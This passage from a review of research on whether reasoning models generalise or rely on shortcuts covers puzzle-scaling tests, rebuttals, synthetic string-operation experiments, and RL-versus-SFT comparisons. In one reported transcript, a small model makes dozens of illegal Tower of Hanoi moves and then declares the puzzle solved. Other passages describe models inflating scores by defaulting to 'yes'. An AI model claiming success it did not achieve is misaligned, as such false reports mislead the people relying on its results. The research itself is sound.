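A preference for likely text fits the definition of a shortcut, since nearly everything that people encode and decode is likely text. But a model can have this preference and still follow the decoding procedure. Suppose it decodes most letters correctly and then replaces any odd-looking word with a more likely one. This would fix some of its mistakes on ordinary messages but introduce errors on unusual ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could enter as the model writes each token or as it selects between possible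 chains of thought. They could not check because OpenAI kept o1's chain of thought hidden.

Newer reasoning models can also get deceptively high scores by answering "yes" too often. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) covers seven public models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether a set of conditions such as "A or B" and "not A or B" can all hold at once. To keep models from scoring well by defaulting to "yes", the researchers required each "yes" to come with true and false values for A, B and so on that satisfy all the conditions.

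### Four puzzles that grow

The second kind of test keeps the rules the same and makes the problem bigger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). For each puzzle size, they collected 25 attempts per model and checked every move with a simulator. Most models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed at size *N* | Approximate point of collapse |
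|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *N* disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 | 8 disks, 255 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (*N* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour, 24 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *N* actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs, 11 moves |
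| Blocks World | Rearrange *N* blocks into a given stack, moving only top blocks | Grows roughly in line with *N* | 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same underlying network. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning versions did better, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. Reasoning training let the models handle larger puzzles before failing, but did not prevent the failure. This agrees with earlier work that Shojaee and colleagues cite, in which Valmeekam and colleagues found o1 much better than previous models at planning puzzles.

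Claude's chains of thought followed a similar pattern. On small puzzles, the right solution often appeared early, followed by wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tended to appear late, after several wrong attempts, and on large puzzles it did not appear.

The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but they began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, even though they were mostly far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers interpreted this as a basic limit on how much a model's reasoning can scale with the difficulty of a problem.

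They also put a solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the collapse came at about the same point. They concluded that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. This is reasonable for Tower of Hanoi, because the recursive method in the prompt determines every move. But the method for Checker Jumping was a search that tries each possible move and backs up from dead ends. Carrying it out by hand can take far more than the 24 moves of the finished solution, so the models still had to do more than follow a short list of instructions.

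### Objections and re-runs

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which is credited to the AI model Claude Opus. Lawsen objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across, yet the original test counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs, and they point out that the collapse mostly began at three pairs, where a solution exists.

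Lawsen also argues that the models ran into output limits on Tower of Hanoi. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 takes about 82,000, over the limit of 64,000. But the collapse came at around eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models cut long lists short on their own, citing one output that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

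Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move comes much earlier than an output limit would explain. It typically came around move 40 or 50 on eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves on ten disks. This is a good answer, because a list that was only cut short would contain no illegal moves before the cutoff. Output limits do affect some tests, though. In the 2026 test of logical conditions, Phi4-reasoning-plus often exceeded its limit on problems of moderate size and left no readable answer.

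Lawsen's third objection was that a list of moves is the wrong thing to ask for. He had several models write a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high and the answers used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning.

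The program works for any number of disks, so a model that can write it has the procedure in some form, even if it memorised the program. This makes it unlikely that the models failed at eight disks because they only had a method for small stacks. But it doesn't show that they could find a method for a puzzle with no published solution.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To get around output limits, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting where the last one ended. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

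In River Crossing, by contrast, the size of the puzzle had little to do with its difficulty. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs when the boat held three, because very few sequences of moves solve those puzzles.

The large puzzles are probably easier because they can be solved by repeating one pattern. With a boat for four, one pair can stay on board and fetch the others one pair at a time. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings, but the model only has to keep track of which pair is next. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three has no such pattern, so the model has to search for a solution.

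### How small errors add up

A model that knows the method for Tower of Hanoi can solve it without search, but longer solutions give it more chances to make a mistake. If errors are independent and never corrected, a model that gets each move right with probability *p* completes all *L* moves with probability *p*ᴸ. A ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve it about 36% of the time.

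| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

The model in each column uses the same correct method at every size and makes the same proportion of mistakes. Its accuracy still collapses within a few disks because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A correct method carried out with some mistakes would therefore produce a sharp collapse, so the collapse by itself is not evidence of a shortcut.

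Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) drew the opposite conclusion in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles that ranged from Tower of Hanoi to Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The newer models still collapsed, with accuracy often falling by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. The researchers argue that a model with a real algorithm would decline gradually, whereas an abrupt decline points to pattern matching. But they also give the formula above for Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse.

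The same calculation applies when the puzzle is split into short requests. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the need for long outputs this way, but all 255 moves still had to be right. At 99% accuracy per move, their model would have solved the eight-disk puzzle about once in 13 attempts.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether the collapse came from sampling, the random choice of each token from the model's predictions, by turning sampling off for DeepSeek-R1. The collapse remained. On Tower of Hanoi it came slightly earlier, and the model solved nothing at eight disks, compared with 18.2% of attempts with sampling. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not slips in general, because a model that always picks its most probable token still makes a mistake when that token is wrong.

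A constant error rate doesn't fit the results either. If the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically comes around move 40 or 50, the model makes a mistake on at least 2% of its moves. At that rate it would solve the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time, so mistakes must have become more frequent as the stack grew. The same model got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

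This has at least two possible explanations. Larger stacks may be harder to keep track of, which would be a weakness in execution. Or the model may have memorised the widely available solutions for small stacks but had to work out the larger ones. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

A transcript sometimes gives a hint about why a model failed. In *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, attempted a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It made legal moves up to move 22, then put disk 5 on a peg that already held the smaller disk 3. After dozens more illegal moves, it stopped at move 63 and declared the puzzle solved. The first illegal move suggests that the model had lost track of the position. It may also have been partly following a remembered six-disk solution, since the shortest solution takes 63 moves for six disks and 127 for seven.

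Solution length is less likely to explain Claude's failures on River Crossing with three pairs, because it typically failed at about the fourth of 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of the puzzle at this size. A simpler explanation may be that Claude misapplied the rule, which would cause failures at any size. In one chain of thought, for a puzzle with only two pairs, it sent both actors across, left both agents behind, and then rejected the position as a violation, although no actor was with an agent.

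### Separating execution from method

A task that needs no planning is a better test of execution. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the model repeats one simple step many times, looking something up and combining it with the result so far. Ordinary models could complete at most a few of these steps in a single turn without a chain of thought, but many more with one, as the theory of written steps predicts.

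The researchers also found that a model's own earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning. Removing the earlier turns from the model's input reduced the effect, while asking the model to check its answers did not fully eliminate it. In Tower of Hanoi, self-conditioning can't cause the first wrong move in an attempt, but it does make a model less likely to succeed when it tries to repair a mistake in a draft solution.

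In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) kept errors from accumulating. A model has to uncover a hidden formula one term at a time from labelled examples, but the researchers supply the correct earlier terms and score the model only on the next one. Each term is true if certain bits of the input are all 1. The label is 1 if an odd number of the terms switched on in that example are true.

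Suppose the first two terms are "bits 1 and 2" and "bits 2 and 4", the third is unknown, and all three are switched on. For the input 11001, the first term is true and the second is false. If the label is 0, the number of true terms must be even, so the third term must also be true. Its bits must therefore be among bits 1, 2 and 5, which are the ones set to 1. A few more examples narrow the choice to the right answer.

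The researchers designed the task to block shortcuts. They chose the terms at random, so the earlier terms give no hint about the next one. As the number of earlier terms grows, the labels become closer to noise for a solver that ignores those terms. In simulations, only a solver that used both the earlier terms and the new examples stayed accurate.

Language models working without tools got worse at finding the next term as the formula grew, and small models collapsed sooner than frontier models. Accumulated errors can't explain the decline, because the earlier terms were always correct. But each new term takes more work than the last, since the model has to evaluate all the known terms on every example. Koplow and colleagues did not observe the same collapse when the models could write and run code.

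Ignoring the earlier terms could also explain why the models without tools did well on short formulas and badly on long ones. The results with code make this less likely, because a program that finds the next term in a long formula has to use the earlier terms correctly. The models could therefore specify the right calculation, and their main problem was carrying it out reliably. Lawsen's result on Tower of Hanoi is similar, but these problems were randomly generated, so the models are very unlikely to have memorised the solutions.

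### Familiarity and difficulty

Researchers who test released models have to estimate which problems are familiar to the models. McCoy and colleagues base their estimate on how often a task appears on the Internet, which is sensible but gives them little information about the data OpenAI used for reinforcement learning. Mirzadeh and colleagues also rely on indirect evidence, since they suspect contamination because of the models' scores. Testing models on matched sets of newly written problems, such as GSM1k, is a more direct way to check for contamination.

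Shojaee and colleagues' explanation for River Crossing, that large versions of the puzzle may be rare on the web, has the same weakness. Versions with 100 pairs must be rarer still, and Gemini solved those. This doesn't refute the explanation, because Gemini is a different model and had a larger boat, but it does show that a model can solve instances it has almost certainly never seen when they follow a simple pattern.

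An altered problem may also be harder for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Someone who has mastered base-ten arithmetic will be slower and less accurate in base nine. An extra clause can add steps or make the question ambiguous, and a larger puzzle nearly always takes more moves. Accuracy can therefore drop even if the model uses the same procedure on both versions.

The cipher comparison largely avoids this problem. Moving letters 12 places takes the same steps as moving them 13 places, and an unlikely message takes the same steps as a likely one of equal length. In the kiwi problem, the suspected shortcut leads to a particular wrong answer, 185, and two models gave it. An illegal move in Tower of Hanoi provides neither kind of evidence. Researchers would have to know which solutions were in a model's training data to tell whether it had worked out the method or memorised the moves.

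## Experiments with models whose training data is fully known

Researchers can be certain what is new to a model only if they generate all of its training data and train it from scratch. They usually choose artificial tasks, such as rearranging strings of letters, because ordinary text contains partial hints about almost any realistic task. If no training example combines two operations, a problem that combines them is new to the model. The drawback is that such a model is usually small and has learned nothing except the task.

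### Rotating and shifting letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a test environment called DataAlchemy around two operations on short strings. Rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and a cyclic shift moves the first letter to the end of the string. A typical problem applies two operations in a row.

| Operations | Start | Working | Answer |
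|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate, then shift | APPLE | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| Shift, then rotate | APPLE | PPLEA | CCYRN |
| Rotate twice | APPLE | NCCYR | APPLE |
| Shift twice | APPLE | PPLEA | PLEAP |

Each operation appeared only as a symbol, with no explanation in words. The models learned by imitation to write the intermediate string and then the answer, which amounts to a very short chain of thought. An attempt counted as correct only if both matched exactly.

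The models scored 100% on pairs of operations from the training data, 0.01% on a new pair of familiar operations, and zero when one or both operations were new. The zeros are not very informative, because if every training example is a rotation, even a person couldn't work out from them what the symbol for a shift means.

The result for new pairs of operations is more informative, because the training data included both operations in each pair. Zhao and colleagues also scored the reasoning steps and the final answer separately.

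| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Working right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models did the first operation correctly but then applied the wrong second one. For example, a model trained only on rotate–shift had to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then shifted it to get HFCU instead of rotating it back to HUSP. In the last two rows, the models' steps are wrong, but the answer is still right because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order.

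These errors are good evidence of a shortcut because they follow a cue in the training data. In the first row of the table, every training problem that begins with a rotation continues with a shift, so a model can ignore the second symbol whenever the first means "rotate". On the test pair, this rule produces the correct working but the wrong answer.

The rule also accounts for the 0.01%. Rotating ANAN gives NANA, and so does shifting it, so a model that picks the wrong operation still gets the right answer. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

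### Length, format and recovery

The models also failed when the length changed. After training on strings of exactly four letters, they scored zero on strings of two, three, five and six. Given the five letters IGLLQ to rotate and shift, one model output TYYV instead of TYYDV. Packing the training examples together so that the model trained on a range of lengths helped, but padding them to a fixed length did not.

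Changing the number of operations had the same effect. One model was trained only on problems that required two rotations. When it had to rotate AABD once, it added extra letters to its working and answered AABD, the result of rotating twice. When the training data mixed one-step and two-step problems, raising the share of one-step problems improved the one-step score and lowered the two-step score.

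For the format tests, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. Scores fell steadily as more symbols were changed, and insertions lowered them most. Changes to the string or the operations lowered scores more than changes elsewhere in the question. These results are harder to interpret, since a question whose string is missing a letter is arguably a different problem.

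Supervised fine-tuning easily repaired the failures on new operations. The models quickly learned the unseen kind of problem even when it made up only about three in every 20,000 training examples. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens what counts as familiar. But a model that had only memorised those few examples would still fail on nearly all other strings. The quick recovery suggests that the models already had most of the procedure and needed a few examples in which the cue no longer led to the right answer.

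### The total-variation bound

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and works only near that data. They support this with a bound on the error:

$$R_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on the test problems, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on *n* training examples, and *B* is the largest possible loss. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The important term is Δ, the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of problems, so it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no problems in common.

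Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0. If 5% of the test problems are of a new kind and the rest follow the training distribution, Δ is 0.05, and a model with a perfect training score has an error of at most about 10%, ignoring the last term. But if all the training strings have four letters and all the test strings have five, Δ is 1 and the bound on the error is 200%, which every model satisfies, including one that has learned the procedure and makes no mistakes.

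An upper bound on error can't prove that a model will fail, because it only limits how large the error can be. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* does prove a minimum error, but only for a model that uses nothing except the shortcut. Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on success that falls exponentially as problems become less familiar. However, they assume that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, and the decline follows from that assumption. The evidence for their conclusion therefore comes from the experiments.

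### Too few operations to learn from

One objection to these experiments is that two operations give a model little reason to learn how to combine operations in general. Two operations make only four ordered pairs, and if one pair is left out, one of the operations is always followed by the same operation in training, so the model can ignore the second symbol whenever that operation comes first. Twenty operations would make 400 pairs, and leaving out a few would still leave each operation with many different successors, so the model would have to read the second symbol.

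Zhao and colleagues also tested a third operation, reversing the string. Unlike rotation, reversal gives a different result depending on whether it comes before or after a shift. Models trained to shift and then reverse scored zero when they had to reverse and then shift, on both the working and the answer. This confirms that the earlier correct answers with incorrect working depended on the order not mattering. But each of these models trained on at most three pairs made from two operations, so the test doesn't answer the objection.

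An older study suggests that variety in training matters a great deal. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), transformers learned 30 to 100 different chains of five functions, writing out each step, and then handled 3,125 unseen chains almost perfectly. Transformers trained only on single functions could not combine them. The two studies differ in more than the number of combinations, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause, but the older one does show that a transformer trained from scratch can sometimes combine familiar operations in new ways.

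### Adding reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues trained their models only by imitation. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), Ni, Tan and colleagues used similar tasks to test whether reinforcement learning would repair the failures. They pre-trained models with about 45 million parameters on 67 million examples, fine-tuned them on 2,000 familiar ones, and then applied GRPO with 1,000 problems. The two operations were a cyclic shift and traversal, which replaced each symbol with another according to a fixed table.

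In the main test of composition, the familiar problems used the same operation twice, and the composite problems used one shift and one traversal. Models pre-trained without composite examples scored 0% on composite problems both before and after GRPO. When composite problems made up 2.5% of the pre-training data, the models scored 75% before GRPO. GRPO added up to 6 percentage points for shift–traversal and up to 10 for traversal–shift, depending on how much of the pre-training data was composite. Most of the improvement therefore came from pre-training.

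The objection about variety applies here too. If every familiar problem repeats the same operation, the model can ignore the second symbol, and this shortcut never fails. If even 2.5% of the 67 million examples don't repeat the operation, the shortcut fails on about 1.7 million of them.

Ni and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. GRPO normally maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model, and the weight of the penalty is *β*. If the base model answers a problem correctly with probability *Q*, the ideal solution to this optimisation problem answers it correctly with probability

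$$\frac{Q\,a}{(1-Q) + Q\,a}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}$$

Training thus multiplies the odds of a right answer by *a*, so a model that starts with no chance of a right answer still has none afterward. If *a* is 100, training raises a 1% chance to about 50%, but raises a one-in-a-million chance to only 0.01%.

But a language model rarely gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, and the penalty can be very weak. If *β* is 0.001, *a* is greater than 10⁴³⁴, so the ideal solution would be right almost every time even if the starting probability were tiny. In practice, the model may never sample a correct answer to learn from. If it has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt and makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, the chance of even one success is less than 2%.

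A score of 0% doesn't always mean that a model lacks the skill. Models pre-trained on only two-step and three-step traversals scored 0% on one-step problems, but GRPO on one-step problems raised this by about 6 points. Ni and colleagues explain that the longer tasks include the single step. Models pre-trained on one-step and two-step traversals still solved no three-step problems after GRPO. When pre-training included some three-step problems, GRPO added 8 to 39 points.

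### Longer problems and new settings

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used more varied data and got a more favourable result. They generated arithmetic word problems with a chosen number of operations, each set in a zoo, a group of schools or a film festival. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of these problems, then applied GRPO with about 200,000 problems.

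They counted an attempt as correct only if every required step and the final answer were right, so the pass@k scores exclude most shortcuts that happened to reach the right answer.

The pre-training problems had 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts (pass@128), the base model could solve nearly all problems in this range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. On problems within the pre-training range, GRPO raised accuracy on a single attempt but not pass@128. After GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 also improved on those with 15 to 20, a range that neither stage of training had included. The largest gain outside the pre-training range was 42 points.

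The reward stopped improving when all the GRPO training problems had 17 to 20 operations, as it did when the model could already solve the problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend problems at the "edge of competence", which the model usually fails but sometimes solves over many attempts. This fits GRPO, which needs both successes and failures in a group.

The gains on longer problems seem to conflict with Ni and colleagues' finding that GRPO could not extend one-step and two-step training to three steps. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues pre-trained their model on problems of nine different lengths, which favored learning a step that it could repeat. But their model also trained on about 200 times as many problems during GRPO and could already solve some of them, so the two experiments don't show which difference was decisive.

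The researchers then tested transfer to a new setting. In pre-training, the model saw problems of every length set in a zoo, but any problems it saw set in schools were the simplest kind, with two operations. Reinforcement learning used both settings equally and covered 2 to 20 operations. The model failed to transfer its skill to the schools when the simple school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training. At 1% it succeeded, even on school problems with 20 operations.

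The 1% threshold does not always apply, because the content of the examples matters as well as their number. In another experiment, school problems again made up 0.1% of pre-training but covered the full range of lengths. This was enough for substantial transfer, even when reinforcement learning used no school problems.

Zhang and colleagues also rewarded correct steps, not just correct answers, which raised single-attempt accuracy on the longest problems by 4 to 5 points. This supports the case for process rewards, although they could check each step against an exact solution for every problem. Their score also required correct steps, so the process reward trained the model directly on part of what the test measured.

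### Later experiments

Ran-Milo and colleagues built on this framework in 2026. They started from a small model that had learned from worked solutions to easier problems, then rewarded only its final answers. After training on problems of difficulty 20 alone, it scored 43.15% on new problems of that difficulty. Training on an even mix of difficulties from 1 to 20 raised this to 84.77%, and a mix that stopped at 17 still gave 78.68%. Easy problems still helped in a separate comparison that kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same.

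They also examined how a trained Qwen model reached its answers on a simpler version of the task, in which the relevant variables form a single chain. Another language model classified 98 of a sample of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back to a known value and then calculating forward. This is better evidence than the score alone that the model followed a procedure, but it covers only correct solutions, and only their written working.

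*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on individual data-structure operations with training on tasks that combine them, and also found that practicing the operations separately was not enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports gains on several composition benchmarks from rewards based only on the final output.

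### From small models to large ones

The percentages in these experiments do not apply to models trained on trillions of tokens. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, as many as Zhang and colleagues used for their model's entire pre-training. Large training sets also contain far more varied combinations, so a cue that always predicts the right answer in a two-operation task may often predict the wrong one in ordinary text. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which also uses string operations, argues that synthetic tasks can isolate causes but can't replace real benchmarks.

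Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. This suggests that size alone does not remove the shortcut. The larger models were trained on the same narrow tasks, though, so the experiments did not test the effect of broader data.

They also fine-tuned two released models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter tasks. Both scored 100% on familiar pairs, but on new pairs LLaMA scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both scored close to zero on problems with one or three steps. Broad pre-training therefore did not stop the models from learning a shortcut during fine-tuning.

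That is a useful warning about fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that these models couldn't combine operations. The fine-tuning used about three million examples (24,000 steps of 128 examples each) in one rigid format, and the symbols for the operations had no meaning to the models beforehand. A fairer test of what they learned in pre-training would describe the operations in words and skip the fine-tuning.

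Ran-Milo and colleagues provide the best evidence that a small-model result also holds in models with ordinary pre-training, having found the same benefit from easy problems in Qwen2.5-3B. The link between exposure to relevant examples in pre-training and later gains is harder to check. Ni and colleagues report that GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 31.2 points on a mathematics test and 5.2 on a pharmacology test, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 and 16.7. Differences in pre-training could explain these results, but the researchers can't count the relevant examples in either model's training data.

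## Reinforcement learning against imitation when the rules change

Researchers do control any further training they give a released model, so they can train one copy by imitation and another by reinforcement learning on the same task, then change the task's rule. The best-known comparison of this kind is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning scored higher, but researchers have since disputed the reason.

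### Two tasks with a changed rule

The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta that accepts text and images. In the first task, a card game, the model gets four cards and has to make 24 using each card's number exactly once. In training, J, Q and K all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of these face cards. Here is the hand A, 3, K, 6 under both rules, with the ace as 1.

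| Rule | Numbers | A solution |
|---|---|---|
| K counts as 10 | 1, 3, 10, 6 | 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24 |
| K counts as 13 | 1, 3, 13, 6 | (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24 |

A model that has learned to treat every K as 10 will give the first formula under both rules, so its mistakes are easy to recognise.

In the second task, the model follows written directions through city streets and chooses an action at each point. In training it turns by compass direction, such as "north" or "southwest". In the test it has to use relative turns, such as "left" or "slightly right".

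Chu and colleagues first gave the model some SFT, then continued from that point with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. These are the scores under the new rules.

| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
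| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation scores count single steps. Whole routes were much harder, and in the image version neither method completed more than 1% of them.

The damage from SFT is large and consistent. The gain from reinforcement learning in the card game is small, since the model still failed on 85% of the hands. The gain also seems to depend on retries. The model had up to five tries at each hand, with a message from an automatic checker after each failure, and a hand counted as solved if any try produced a correct formula. In separate runs, reinforcement learning added 0.48 points with one try and 5.99 points with ten.

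The prompt always states what J, Q and K are worth, so the model only has to read and apply the new rule. But in training the stated value was always 10, and a model that ignored the statement still earned the full reward, so reinforcement learning could not have taught the model to read the rule. More likely, the model could already follow such instructions, and SFT destroyed that ability while reinforcement learning mostly preserved it. One possible reason is that SFT keeps raising the probability of writing "10" for a K long after the model has learned to do so, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model little once the reward matches the prediction.

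The low card scores may also be due to contradictory prompts. In the paper's sample test prompts, the instructions give the new values, but the answer template still lists J, Q and K as 10. This explanation depends on the real prompts containing the same line.

Chu and colleagues also changed the images while keeping the rules. After training on black cards, the model's score on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with SFT. After training in New York, its success rate on routes in cities around the world rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with SFT. The route test had only 18 routes, so the fall was a single route, but the rise was 11.

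### A prompt that never varied

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that SFT fails on the new rules because every training prompt states the same rule. A model can then ignore the stated rule, a shortcut that works on all the training data. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

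To check the explanation, they built fake versions of the tests, in which the prompt states a new rule but the scoring follows the old one. In Sokoban, for example, the prompt says to write "1" for up, but only "up" counts as correct. After SFT, Qwen scored 98% on the ordinary puzzles and zero when the moves had new names, but 93% on the fake version. It could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new move names. Llama showed the same pattern in the card game, scoring 71% on ordinary hands, zero when the face cards counted as 5 or 7, and 68% on the fake version.

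Varying the rule in training fixed this. When each Sokoban example used four random words for the moves and the prompt explained them, scores on unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, and scores on the fake version fell to zero. Chu and colleagues had blamed SFT itself, because it also failed when they trained on more varied attempts that included mistakes and the checker's messages. But those attempts all used the same card values, so the model could still fit them without reading the rule.

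Varying the rule improved performance much less on the test that started the dispute, in which J, Q and K count as 11, 12 and 13.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, one rule | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 7% | 6% |
| SFT on written reasoning, one rule | 86% | 86% |
| SFT on written reasoning, varied rules | 89% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 80% | 76% |

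With varied rules but no written reasoning, the models solved 64% to 72% of hands when the face cards counted as 5 or 7. They probably did poorly with 11, 12 and 13 because they had never trained on numbers above 10. They also solved at most 4% of hands that contained a number from 14 to 19, even though the value of the face cards was not the obstacle in those hands. The claim that varied prompts resolve the failures of SFT is therefore right for Sokoban and for small card values, but not for this test, where written reasoning accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

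To get that reasoning, Lin and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each task with reinforcement learning. They then sampled 16 of its attempts per problem and kept the correct ones. The result shows that imitation can pass on a method that works under new rules, but Qwen3-8B, the model being imitated, had been trained with reinforcement learning.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is also less even than it looks. Llama solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning, so that training run had largely failed even under the original rules. For each method, the researchers used the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the highest average score on the tests themselves.

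### Forgetting and recovery

The length of SFT also matters. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the card experiment and tested the model at many checkpoints. Llama had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50, but its score under the new rule kept rising until about checkpoint 140, which suggests that its arithmetic was improving. That score then declined while its score under the training rule kept improving, so the usual signs of overfitting did not appear.

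Reinforcement learning restored much of the lost ability and slightly reduced performance under the training rule, but it never beat the best SFT checkpoint. According to this account, Chu and colleagues saw such a large advantage for reinforcement learning because they compared it with SFT that had run for too long. Their starting model improved with reinforcement learning, which fits this account if that model was already past its peak.

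Developers can find the peak only by testing the model under the new rule, and they rarely know in advance which rule will change. Jin and colleagues therefore liken reinforcement learning to methods that limit overfitting automatically, because it repairs some of the damage without requiring developers to find the best checkpoint.

The repair worked only from SFT checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the ordinary hands. Outside that range, successes or failures were too rare to give a useful signal. Chu and colleagues found similar limits. Without SFT, their model wrote long, unstructured answers, such as an unfinished Python program, and reinforcement learning failed to improve it. Reinforcement learning also could not restore a heavily overtrained navigation model's ability to use the new action words.

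Jin and colleagues also point to problems that have several solutions. The hand above, with K as 13, can also be solved with (13 − 6 + 1) × 3. If the training example contains only (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3, SFT makes the other formula less likely, although it is just as good. Under an outcome reward, both count as correct. This difference may explain why SFT narrows a model's methods, but it is less relevant to navigation, where a route usually has one correct next step.

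In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), models that imitated long chains of thought first got worse on other kinds of problem, then recovered and eventually passed the base model, rather than peaking early and then falling. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without the benefit. A single checkpoint can therefore make SFT look better or worse than it is, depending on the data and on when training stops.

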